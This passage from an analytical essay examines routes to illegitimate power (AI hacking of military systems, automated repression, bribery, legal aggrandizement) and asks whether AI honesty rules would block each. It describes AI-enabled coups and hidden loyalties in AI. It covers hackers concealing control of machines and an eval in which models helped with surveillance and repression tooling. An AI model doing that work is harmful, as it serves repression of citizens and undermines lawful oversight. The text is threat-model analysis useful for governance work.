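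The hackers have to hide the flaws they have found, because the army would otherwise repair them, but they can usually do this by saying nothing. Once the hackers have broken in, commanders wrongly believe that the machines still obey them. The hackers did not create this belief, which was true before the break-in. They only left it uncorrected. On Mahon's account, that is closer to concealment than to deception, unless the hackers also make the control screens show that everything is normal.

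The intruder may still need to trick a machine, for instance by posing as an authorised officer. It is unclear whether this counts as deception, which is usually defined as causing a person to hold a false belief. A developer who wants honesty rules to cover this case should say so, because a rule that protects only people might let an AI present false credentials to a computer. Honesty rules would not stop the earlier search for flaws, and a general ban on that search would also stop defenders, who have to find flaws to repair them.

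Speed further reduces the need for lies. If the hackers wait for months inside the army's systems, they may have to falsify reports whenever someone runs a check. If they strike within minutes, there is hardly time for anyone to ask a question, and commanders could not do much even if the system openly reported its new orders. Forethought's proposed rule against hacking therefore depends very little on what anyone believes. It would give powerful AI hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems, so that they can repair flaws before those capabilities spread more widely. To protect against secret loyalties, Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that humans would control and that would work whatever the AI inside has learned to do. The switch might also stop hacked weapons if the hackers had not disabled it.

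## Automated surveillance and armed force

People who build loyal machines in secret have to hide whom the machines obey until it is too late for anyone to stop them. But a ruler who already commands the police and the army can often use machines for repression openly, since repression frightens people only if they know about it. An AI's honesty may therefore matter less on this route to power than on most others. In the past, such rulers were limited instead by their need for a great many people to carry out the repression.

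### Who does the repressing

Open repression has roughly five steps, and AI can take over part of each.

| Step | People it has needed | What AI can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Secret police, informants, censors | Reading messages and monitoring cameras |
| Identifying | Clerks, registrars, officers who know the faces | Matching faces, phones and payments to names |
| Deterring | Enough police to make punishment likely | Warning messages, automatic fines, blocked accounts |
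| Arresting | Police, judges, jailers | Finding people and processing their cases; perhaps later the arrest itself |
| Firing | Soldiers, and officers who pass on the order | Selecting targets and shooting at them |

Surveillance has taken an enormous amount of labour. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 150,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people. Informants can leave things out of their reports unnoticed, so it is hard to know what their reluctance has prevented.

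Vichy France provides a clearer example of how an official may have obstructed identification. René Carmille ran its statistical service, which processed census data on punch-card machines. According to the journalist Edwin Black, Carmille secretly worked for the resistance and kept the machines from ever tabulating the column that recorded who was Jewish. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau. A much smaller share of Jews died in France than in the Netherlands, where officials kept an excellent register, although historians give several other reasons for the difference.

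Deterrence fails when too many people ignore it. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, even though East German officials had praised that June's massacre in Beijing. The police let them pass. Arrests also require police who are willing to make them, and in Belgrade in October 2000 most of the police gave way to the crowd.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even totalitarian states have depended on people in this way, and that this dependence places two restraints on them. A government can't do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits soldiers and police from, because these forces could overthrow it or stand by while others do. Individual soldiers and units can also refuse particular orders. AI weakens both restraints by letting the state manage with fewer people. The paper offers no data on how often such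 refusals have mattered, but other researchers have tried to count them.

### When soldiers refuse

On the second night of the August 1991 coup attempt against Gorbachev, the plotters ordered the Alpha Group, the KGB's elite counter-terrorism unit, to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out behind a large crowd. Alpha's officers inspected the area, concluded that they could take the building only by killing a great many people, and refused. The coup collapsed the next day.

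They had obeyed a similar order that January in Vilnius, where Soviet forces seized the television tower and 14 civilians died. The leaders in Moscow then denied responsibility, which the unit resented. Alpha's commander, Viktor Karpukhin, took credit for the refusal in August, but some of his officers said they had refused before he did.

This complicates Singh's account that the junta underestimated its own strength, because the junta was right to doubt Alpha, the unit it most needed. An honest adviser would have had to tell the plotters that Alpha would not go.

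One officer's refusal is often not enough to stop an operation. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The army removed him, and a court-martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers took over, and on the night of June 3 his former troops were among those who shot their way into the city.

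A ruler with many units can keep asking until one agrees. If ten units could each do the job and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Refusal protects people much better if the units influence one another, as in the threshold model of a coup, or if few units are suitable and time is short. The Soviet plotters had only a few specialised units and a single night, whereas the Chinese leadership had two weeks and could bring in troops from across the country.

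In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Members of the security forces defected in roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Chenoweth and Stephan count refusing orders as defection. They estimate that the largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60% chance of producing defections, a much higher chance than the smallest had.

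Defection does not explain all of these successes. About 26 of every 100 nonviolent campaigns succeeded without it. At least 27 had defections, so at most 73 did not, and the success rate without defection was at least 26 in 73, or about 36%. Governments also give in because of strikes, foreign pressure or splits among their own politicians. Some soldiers change sides because the campaign is already winning, so their defection is partly a result of its success.

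Governments seem to have become better at resisting protest. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions succeeded after 2010, compared with 65% in the 1990s. Chenoweth attributes much of this decline to the movements themselves, which had become smaller on average and relied too heavily on street demonstrations. If surveillance keeps crowds small, it may also make defections rarer, long before any government has an automated army.

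### Forces built to obey one person

Machines with singular loyalty, openly built to obey one leader, would remove the risk that soldiers refuse his orders. A president could commission a force of armed drones whose public specifications put his commands above those of any court or legislature. When he ordered the drones to surround the parliament, he would not have to persuade them that the deputies were traitors or that other units had already joined. The plan passes the full-knowledge test at this stage because knowing the truth would not enable anyone to stop the drones.

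The test is harder to pass while the force is still being built. A legislature that reads such specifications can refuse to pay for the drones, and officers can see that the drones will make them dispensable. A leader who builds openly therefore needs legislators and officers to comply for months or years, whether out of party loyalty, intimidation or fear of a foreign enemy. A leader who can't count on their compliance has a reason to be vague about whom the drones obey, and then an honest AI that answers legislators' questions becomes an obstacle again.

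Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* (2026) gives an example of how an AI's own good conduct may do little to prevent a coup. A general planning a coup oversees the creation of a new army regiment. He tells the AI managing the project to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. The AI obeys the law itself, but its rules don't prohibit it from creating AI systems that break the law, so it does as he asks. In the alternative version, the AI realises he is planning a coup, refuses and reports him.

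The general is frank with the AI, and the AI can build the regiment without making a false statement to anyone. He still has to keep his plan from the defence ministry, so it isn't as open as the president's. Unless an inspector questions the AI, only a rule about what it may build, or a duty to report him, would stop the plan.

An AI that refused such orders could be a stronger check than human soldiers. The Chinese leadership got around Xu's refusal by finding other officers, but copies of one AI model would mostly respond to the same order in the same way, so asking another copy would achieve little. The ruler would have to retrain the model, disguise the order or buy a different model. But if the model obeys, no one in the force will refuse as Karpukhin did.

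In a March 2026 test, both disguising a request and switching to a different model could get AI help with repression. The political scientist Andy Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, tested five leading models on 138 scenarios, including requests to build systems for mass surveillance and for targeting critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall asked for routine changes to software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose, all five nearly always helped. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

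Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judgment. Newer models may do better. But fixing a bug doesn't involve telling anyone anything false, so training a model to be more honest would not by itself have changed that result.

Human discretion can also do harm, since soldiers who can refuse to shoot demonstrators can also refuse to protect an elected government. But Kulveit and colleagues say the threat of a coup is one of the things that have restrained autocrats. A reliable machine army would remove that threat for both good and bad rulers.

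### Surveillance that people know about

A government that watches people well may seldom need to resort to armed force. The best-known quantitative evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They used a database of news reports to find 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and compared these with almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition AI, and the high-resolution cameras that go with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

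It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because the places that bought most were often those with the most unrest to begin with. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The result held when they allowed for differences in wealth.

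The method shows that protest responded less to the weather, but the economists acknowledge that they could not directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest. Areas that bought cameras may also have hired more police or censored local news more strictly, and censorship would reduce the number of reported incidents. The economists' clearest estimate is for the suppliers, which produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning facial-recognition contracts than before, so spending on repression also funds better technology.

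Newer evidence from outside China is less systematic. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. In 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine, Moscow police also used metro cameras to detain known activists before they could reach a demonstration.

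Surveillance helps a government to catch people and to deter them. Secrecy helps with catching them, because an organiser who doesn't know that the police read her messages will keep incriminating herself. But surveillance can't deter people who don't know about it. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. The surveillance had been going on for years, but readers changed their behaviour only when they learned about it.

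AI can also remove the safety that protesters get from large crowds. Say a police force can arrest 2,000 people in a night, and citizens will protest only if their chance of punishment is below 10%. In a crowd of 5,000 that chance is 40%, but in a crowd of 100,000 it is 2%. Protesting is safe enough once people expect a crowd of more than 20,000, so the government has to convince them that fewer will come. But if cameras identify 30% of any crowd and a computer fines everyone it recognises, the risk is 30% however many people come.

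In the second case, the government can gain by publishing the figure. If the cameras identify only 2% of people, it has to exaggerate, and an honest AI that told citizens the true rate would bring them back into the streets. Better technology therefore helps a police state in the same way that extra regiments help a coup plotter, by making the truth frightening enough that it no longer needs to bluff.

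Even when a state can identify people who break its rules, some still break them. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones, cameras and a reporting app to find women who went without a headscarf, and was sending warnings to the owners of cars they travelled in. Many women in Tehran went bareheaded anyway. The state could identify them, but it still had to decide whether to punish that many people, and it needed officials to carry out the punishments.

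### Hume on opinion

David Hume's essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) contains the classic argument that no ruler can do without cooperation. Hume finds it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since the many are always stronger. He concludes that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", in despotisms as much as in free governments. A sultan of Egypt might force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to lead his Mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, through their opinions.

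The opinion that Hume says governments rest on includes the belief that a government is useful or that it has a right to rule. People can hold such beliefs with good reason, so even if Hume is right, an AI that corrects people's false beliefs wouldn't necessarily bring down a tyrant.

They can also be afraid with good reason. A citizen who believes that the police will shoot her may be right. Hume argues that a tyrant alone can't physically hurt many people. His subjects fear him because they expect others to obey him, so his power over them depends on "the presumed opinion of others". This explains well how fear works, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. If the soldiers will obey, telling everyone the truth confirms the fear. Telling the truth threatens this kind of rule only where the soldiers are less loyal than people suppose, or where each soldier privately wants to refuse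 and wrongly thinks he is alone.

Machines are a more serious problem for Hume, because his argument rests on a ruler needing the support of his soldiers, the Mamluks. An armed drone has no view about who ought to rule, or at least none that its owner has to respect if he chose its training. A citizen who fears the drone is predicting that it will work, rather than relying on what she presumes anyone else thinks.

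Hume's defenders can reply that somebody has to build and repair the drones and supply their chips, and that the ruler must lead those people by their opinions, as the sultan led his Mamluks. For now, even surveillance depends on people. Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's system still relies more on organised human labour than on advanced technology, and estimates that around 1% of the population serve as informants.

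Dependence on mechanics and suppliers constrains a ruler more over years than over days. A soldier's refusal to fire takes effect immediately, but if mechanics refuse to work, the drones keep flying until they break. If 5% of the drones failed each month and nobody repaired any, about half would still be working after 13 months. The ruler could use that time to frighten, pay or replace the mechanics, and perhaps eventually to automate their work. Suppliers may also be abroad or not know what their parts are for. A small group of well-paid technicians is also easier to keep content than an army of conscripts with relatives among the protesters.

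### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon concerned two of the steps above, surveillance and firing weapons, as well as what a government can do when a supplier refuses, though nobody was attempting a coup.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the company's talks with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, broke down. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms.

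Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but that current AI was too unreliable for them. He added that without proper oversight these weapons couldn't exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show every day, which is close to the argument about soldiers refusing orders.

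AP quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, thought existing law and policy made a further restriction unnecessary, according to Just Security. He also argued that some defences have to act faster than people can. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes his example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond.

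The Pentagon mainly objected to a company having any say. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more mildly that a supplier can decline the military's business but creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no role in operational decisions.

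Both arguments have some merit. Elected governments, not companies, are supposed to control armies. Anthropic's wording was also open to dispute because, as Lawfare pointed out, "mass surveillance" has no fixed meaning in American law, and the phrase could cover some legal activities. But the Pentagon's promise to do only what is lawful therefore rules out very little where the law is permissive.

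On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. A few hours later OpenAI had an agreement in principle to replace it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had received guarantees against the same two uses.

The courts have split. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the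 law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

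The case partly supports Hume's defenders. The appeals court reasoned that the military can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", so it depends on its supplier for each new version. But the Pentagon gave itself only 180 days to remove Claude, and it could turn to other companies. Anthropic's refusal, like Xu's, could stop the military only if others refused too. Henderson warned that any replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

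The dispute was about what the military could use Claude for, not whether Claude told the truth. Michael warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, but the California court found that the government had since largely abandoned that argument. Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. A perfectly honest model could have sorted purchased location records of Americans and truthfully described that work to any official who asked.

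## Bribery and other bought support

A ruler who still needs soldiers and officials can buy their support. A president might do this openly, by raising army pay, promoting loyal officers or steering contracts to friendly companies, or secretly, by giving a judge cash. Either way, the recipient need not believe anything false.

Open patronage mostly passes the full-knowledge test. A pay rise for the army works better if every soldier knows about it. But a president may still have to hide the purpose of the pay rise, because legislators would be unlikely to approve the money if they knew he wanted the soldiers to shut down the legislature.

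A secret bribe usually fails the test, because voters, prosecutors or honest colleagues could act if they knew about it. The bribe may work only if everyone else is unaware of it, even though the person bribed need not believe anything false.

### Montesinos's price list

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service, the SIN, under President Alberto Fujimori, who had dissolved Congress in 1992 and then restored it in a weaker form. Montesinos demanded receipts for his bribes, made some recipients sign contracts, and filmed many of the meetings. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), the economists McMillan and Zoido used these records and later testimony to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

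| Who was paid | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | 10 of 69 in the opposition |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges, partly a guess | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

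Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to join the party, two more than he needed for a majority, and five others to stay in their own parties as informants. He paid the largest television channel $1.5 million, about a hundred times what a typical legislator got.

McMillan and Zoido infer that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos was willing to pay the most to remove it. They give two reasons why the bribes were so large. Montesinos could replace a legislator who asked for too much with another, but even one unbribed channel could do serious damage. Television also creates common knowledge, so citizens who learn of a crime from a broadcast have more reason to expect others to join them in protest.

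The first reason weakens the inference. If judges were cheap because many were for sale, their low price is weak evidence of how much Montesinos needed the courts. He did need them to deal with Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, who said he had turned down $19 million. After the channel investigated the SIN and Montesinos's income, the government stripped the Israeli-born Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship. The law barred foreigners from owning a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to the minority shareholders. McMillan and Zoido accept that the checks depend on one another, but argue that control of the courts would have been worth little to Montesinos without control of the media.

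The Ivcher affair was public and brought protests in Lima and a critical resolution from the US House of Representatives, but the government kept the channel. Bribery drew less attention and probably did the government less political harm.

### Who had to stay ignorant

The people Montesinos bribed knew what they were selling. Channel 2's contract let him review each day's news before it aired and forbade any item on a candidate without his written approval. It also set a penalty of 1% a day if he paid late. One legislator signed a promise to take instructions directly from him.

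Viewers, on the other hand, had to keep believing that journalists chose the news, and litigants had to believe that judges were impartial. A bribed legislator's vote is legally valid until someone challenges it, but he needs an answer when reporters ask why he changed parties. Congress had to stay ignorant as well. It did not supervise the SIN's secret budget, which grew more than fiftyfold in ten years, and other ministries gave Montesinos more cash.

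Much of this required only silence. *The Permanent Coup* (2005), a history of Fujimori's rule, describes officials who routinely refused to give information to legislators and the press, and cited national security when anyone asked about Montesinos's enormous income. When that failed, they lied. An honest but obedient AI could have scheduled the payments, drafted the contracts and cut the forbidden items from the evening news, because none of these tasks involves a false statement. It would have been less useful to the tabloids, which took money to run headlines and printed hundreds of smears against journalists, including one they called an "undercover terrorist".

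Montesinos also rewarded people in ways anyone could see. He controlled army promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 of the top posts. Thirteen of these appointees had been his classmates at the military academy. State advertising rose by 52% in two years, and much of it went to friendly media. The government might have had to lie about why it chose these officers and outlets, but exposing the reason would not by itself have removed the generals from their posts.

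### The Kouri video

On September 14, 2000, two opposition congressmen, Luis Iberico and Fernando Olivera, released a video of Montesinos paying their colleague Alberto Kouri $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, had taken the video from his office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down. But he had never bribed Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and it showed the video repeatedly.

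Activists put up large screens in the streets so that people without cable could watch. The other channels then began covering the video, perhaps because too many people had already seen or heard about it for silence to work. Kouri went on television to explain that the money was a personal loan. Fujimori threatened to dismiss Montesinos, who replied that he had enough other tapes to "set the prairie on fire". Within ten weeks both men had left the country and Fujimori had sent his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo. Federico Salas, the prime minister who announced the resignation in Lima, later confessed to taking $30,000 a month from Montesinos.

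Independent newspapers had accused the government of corruption for years, and many Peruvians suspected they were right. Montesinos could answer printed accusations with denials and counter-accusations, but he couldn't do much about film of himself handing over the cash, particularly once everyone knew that everyone else had seen it.

The video was only one cause of the government's fall. McMillan and Zoido point out that growth had slowed to 1.2% a year and that the blatantly rigged election that spring had already set off protests. Santander Joo and Domínguez Avila (2019), in *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government*, argue that the regime's own electoral and institutional rules also contributed. In Ukraine the same year, an opposition politician released secret recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma could be heard ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate the presidential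 vote. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited them out. So secrecy was probably essential to Montesinos's network, but a government can sometimes survive losing it.

### Why supporters doubt a leader's promises

No court will enforce a bribery deal. Montesinos mostly paid monthly, so anyone who broke an agreement lost the next instalment, and his films of the payments gave each side the means to ruin the other. These methods suit a ruler who needs a steady supply of votes and favourable news. They work less well for coup plotters, who need supporters to take the risk first and can offer most of the reward only once they control the treasury.

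*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) examines why supporters may not believe a leader's promise to reward them. They will fight for him only if they expect a reward after victory. Once he has won, he needs them less and can save money by not paying. They can foresee this, so his promise may be worthless to them even if he means it when he makes it.

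Suppose a plotter promises a colonel a reward worth 100. If the coup fails, the colonel loses 40. If it succeeds and the leader cheats him, he gets nothing, and if he stays out he also gets nothing. (All these figures are invented.) With a chance of success *p* and a chance of being cheated *q*, joining is worthwhile if

p(1 − q) × 100 > (1 − p) × 40

| Chance of success | Colonel joins if the chance of being cheated is below |
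|---|---|
| 30% | about 7% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% |

The more likely a colonel thinks a coup is to succeed, the less he needs to trust the plotter's promise of a reward. Suppose the reward is worth 100 to him, being cheated is worth 0, and a failed coup is worth −40. If he thinks the coup has a 50% chance of success and the risk of being cheated is 70%, joining is worth 15 − 20 = −5, so he doesn't join. The plotter could raise the reward above 133, but he would then have more to gain by cheating. He could instead convince the colonel that the chance of success is 60%, which makes joining worth 18 − 16 = 2. Plotters whose promises nobody trusts therefore have another reason to exaggerate their support.

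Myerson proposes that the leader give his supporters a "court", a forum where they meet, hear one another's complaints and can turn on him together. A leader who deals with each supporter separately can cheat one without the others noticing. In a court, even one supporter's unexplained absence may be a warning to the rest. Submitting to their judgment helps the leader because it makes his promises believable.

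His model shows how strong the court has to be. A ruler collects an income *R* and faces challengers at random intervals, on average λ of them per period. Each supporter, whom Myerson calls a captain, bears a cost *c* in every battle and discounts future income at a rate δ. If the ruler's chance of winning is *p*, a captain will fight only for a regular income of at least

y = c(δ + λ) / p

In Myerson's example, the ruler's income is R = 90, a captain's cost of fighting for him is c = 5, the discount rate is δ = 0.05, and challengers arrive at a rate of λ = 0.2. The ruler and his challengers each end up with 30 captains, so each side has a one-half chance of winning. The ruler must then pay each captain c(δ + λ) / 0.5 = 5 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 2.5 for his support, or 75 of his 90 in total.

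By Myerson's formulas, a ruler who keeps paying his captains can expect future income worth (90 − 75) / (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100 today. If he stops paying them, he keeps all 90 until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 90 / 0.25 = 360. So he will cheat even though every captain will then abandon him. He pays only if the captains can depose him at once and leave him with nothing. If they can only refuse to fight next time, they will expect him to cheat, and he can't recruit anyone against a rival with 30 captains.

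Myerson concludes that tyrants who turn on their own courtiers, such as Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, must be exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. Those supporters would fail the full-knowledge test, since they would not have helped if they had known the leader would turn on them. But a leader who becomes a tyrant later may not have deceived anyone at the start. The conclusion also leaves out people who follow a leader from conviction, and it fits Ivan badly because he inherited his throne at three.

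### An honest broker among plotters

Plotters who can't trust one another might be able to use AI as a trusted intermediary. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* predicts that secure AI systems will let people share sensitive information with an intermediary that won't disclose it. It supports using such tools for beneficial purposes but warns that they could also help a small group plot a coup. Myerson's paper isn't about AI, so the rest of this argument is inference from his model.

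Suppose that each of twelve colonels would join a coup if at least eight others did. None dares tell a colleague, who might report him. But each could tell the broker in confidence, and the broker could inform them all once nine had pledged, so the plotters would not have to bluff. This works only if the broker is honest, because otherwise the colonels have no more reason to believe its count than the plotters'.

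A broker could also act as the court. Myerson suggests that a clandestine organisation such as al-Qaeda may need a secure base where members can gather with their leaders and build the trust they need to take risks. An AI that truthfully passed on every complaint could help scattered plotters build some of that trust without meeting.

But telling the captains the truth doesn't give them the power to punish the ruler. In Myerson's example, he would still prefer 360 to 100 even if he knew that the broker would inform all 30 captains the moment he cheated one. The broker would need some power over him, such as control of the money. Before the coup there may be little money to control, since ministries and state contracts become available only afterwards. A new ruler might also seize the broker and retrain it. However, Myerson thinks it plausible that a general loss of confidence would immediately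 prompt a challenge, in which case an honest announcement might be enough to deter him.

None of the three standards of honesty would stop an AI from acting as the broker, because it can keep the plot from the government by saying nothing. The wider standards would stop the leader from using the broker to mislead his own colonels, which makes the plot more trustworthy to the people in it. Only a rule against helping with coups would keep the AI from taking part. Officers who want to resist an illegal order could use the same kind of broker.

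An AI could also have made Montesinos's system safer for him. The video got out because he had a human bookkeeper. An honest but obedient AI would not have taken the tape to the opposition, though it would not have lied to an investigator about the payments.

### When the leader will not need his supporters

Automation could have the opposite effect on promises by removing the ruler's selfish reason to keep them. This too is an inference from Myerson's model, in which the ruler pays his captains only because he would lose power without them. If machines could defeat every challenger, the captains could no longer depose him. He could keep the whole income permanently, worth 90 / 0.05 = 1,800, whereas paying the 30 captains would leave him with 15 / 0.05 = 300.

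Generals who expect to be replaced have reason to refuse to help or to demand payment in advance. A leader who still needs them for a year or two therefore has a motive to hide how soon he plans to replace them. An honest AI could make that harder. If a general asked the defence ministry's system how many officers the army would need in three years, and the true answer was almost none, the leader could immediately lose the general's support. If the leader had ordered the system not to discuss the subject, its refusal to answer might worry the general nearly as much.

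The leader could instead give his supporters a share in controlling the machines, for example by having the machines obey only a majority of the founding group. That would be a strong court in Myerson's sense, and it could make his promises more reliable than any past leader's promises to human captains. The group would probably be small. In Myerson's example, supporters who insist on equal shares settle on 18 members instead of 30, because each newcomer then costs the others more.

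The generals may also join without such a guarantee if they expect to lose their jobs whatever they do. Suppose the colonel who valued joining at −5 now believes that the present government will automate the army too, and he values being dismissed at −10. Staying out is then worse than joining, so he joins a leader who he thinks will probably cheat him.

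## Taking power through open changes to the law

Montesinos had to bribe opposition legislators because Fujimori's party lacked a majority. A leader whose party wins two thirds of the seats often doesn't need bribes. His legislators can dismiss hostile judges, rewrite the election law and extend his term in recorded votes on live television.

| Step | Example | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
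| Replacing judges | Hungary lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 in 2012 | Everyone should have the same pension age |
| Extending terms | El Salvador allowed unlimited re-election in 2025 | Voters should decide how long a president stays |
| Changing election rules | Hungary cut its parliament from 386 seats to 199 and redrew the districts | A smaller parliament is cheaper |
| Barring rivals | Venezuela's comptroller barred María Corina Machado from office for 15 years | Alleged corruption |
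| Enforcing laws selectively | Hungary's State Audit Office heavily fined the opposition party Jobbik shortly before the 2018 election | Illegal campaign finance |

Any of these steps can be innocent. Germany puts no limit on how often a chancellor can be re-elected, and many countries make judges retire at a fixed age. These steps become a power grab when a sitting leader combines them so that nobody can stop or replace him.

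Bermeo calls this process executive aggrandizement. She claims it has become more common while open coups and blatant election-day fraud have become rarer. Because the changes pass through a legislature, a referendum or a court, the leader can say he has a democratic mandate for them, and no single step gives his opponents an obvious moment to rally.

Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist and legal scholar at Princeton, makes a stronger claim in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018). Her autocratic legalists win an election, then use the mandate to remove legal limits on themselves, and they plan this deliberately. They borrow rules that exist in respectable democracies, so a critic who objects to one of them will hear that some other country has it too. The damage comes from the combination, which Scheppele calls a "Frankenstate". (The political scientist Javier Corrales had already used "autocratic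 legalism" for Venezuela in 2015, and included the government's habit of not enforcing the law against its friends.)

The two accounts differ on deception. Executive aggrandizement requires only that the leader has enough votes. Scheppele thinks legal forms disguise what the leader is doing, so people who would resist an open dictator don't recognise this one in time.

### El Salvador

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in 2019. In February 2021 his party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly, exactly two thirds, and allies brought his bloc to 64. On May 1, the new Assembly's first day, all 64 voted to dismiss the five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber, and the Assembly then dismissed the attorney general. The judges ruled that night that their dismissal was unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the building.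 When foreign governments objected, Bukele replied on Twitter that he was cleaning house and that it was none of their business.

At the end of August the Assembly forced judges over 60, about a third of the judiciary, to retire. On September 3 the new Constitutional Chamber ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term if he stepped aside six months before it began. Lawyers had read several articles of the constitution as forbidding this, and Bukele had said so in a television interview years earlier.

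In June 2023, eight months before the next election, the Assembly cut its own size from 84 seats to 60 and adopted the D'Hondt formula for allocating them, which favours large parties. Under the old method, a party in a three-seat district won a seat for each full third of the vote, and any remaining seats went to the parties with the largest remainders. If the parties won 70%, 17% and 13%, the leading party would get two seats with 3.3 points left over, and the third seat would go to the party with 17%. Under D'Hondt, the third seat goes to the leading party because its average across three seats, 70 / 3 ≈ 23.3, is higher than the runner-up's 17. The opposition therefore loses its only seat in the district without any miscounting of votes.

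Bukele won the presidential election of February 4, 2024 with about 85% of the vote. His party, Nuevas Ideas, won 54 of the 60 Assembly seats with about 71%. On July 31, 2025 the Assembly voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish the runoff. It also ended Bukele's current term two years early, in 2027, so that he can run for a six-year term then.

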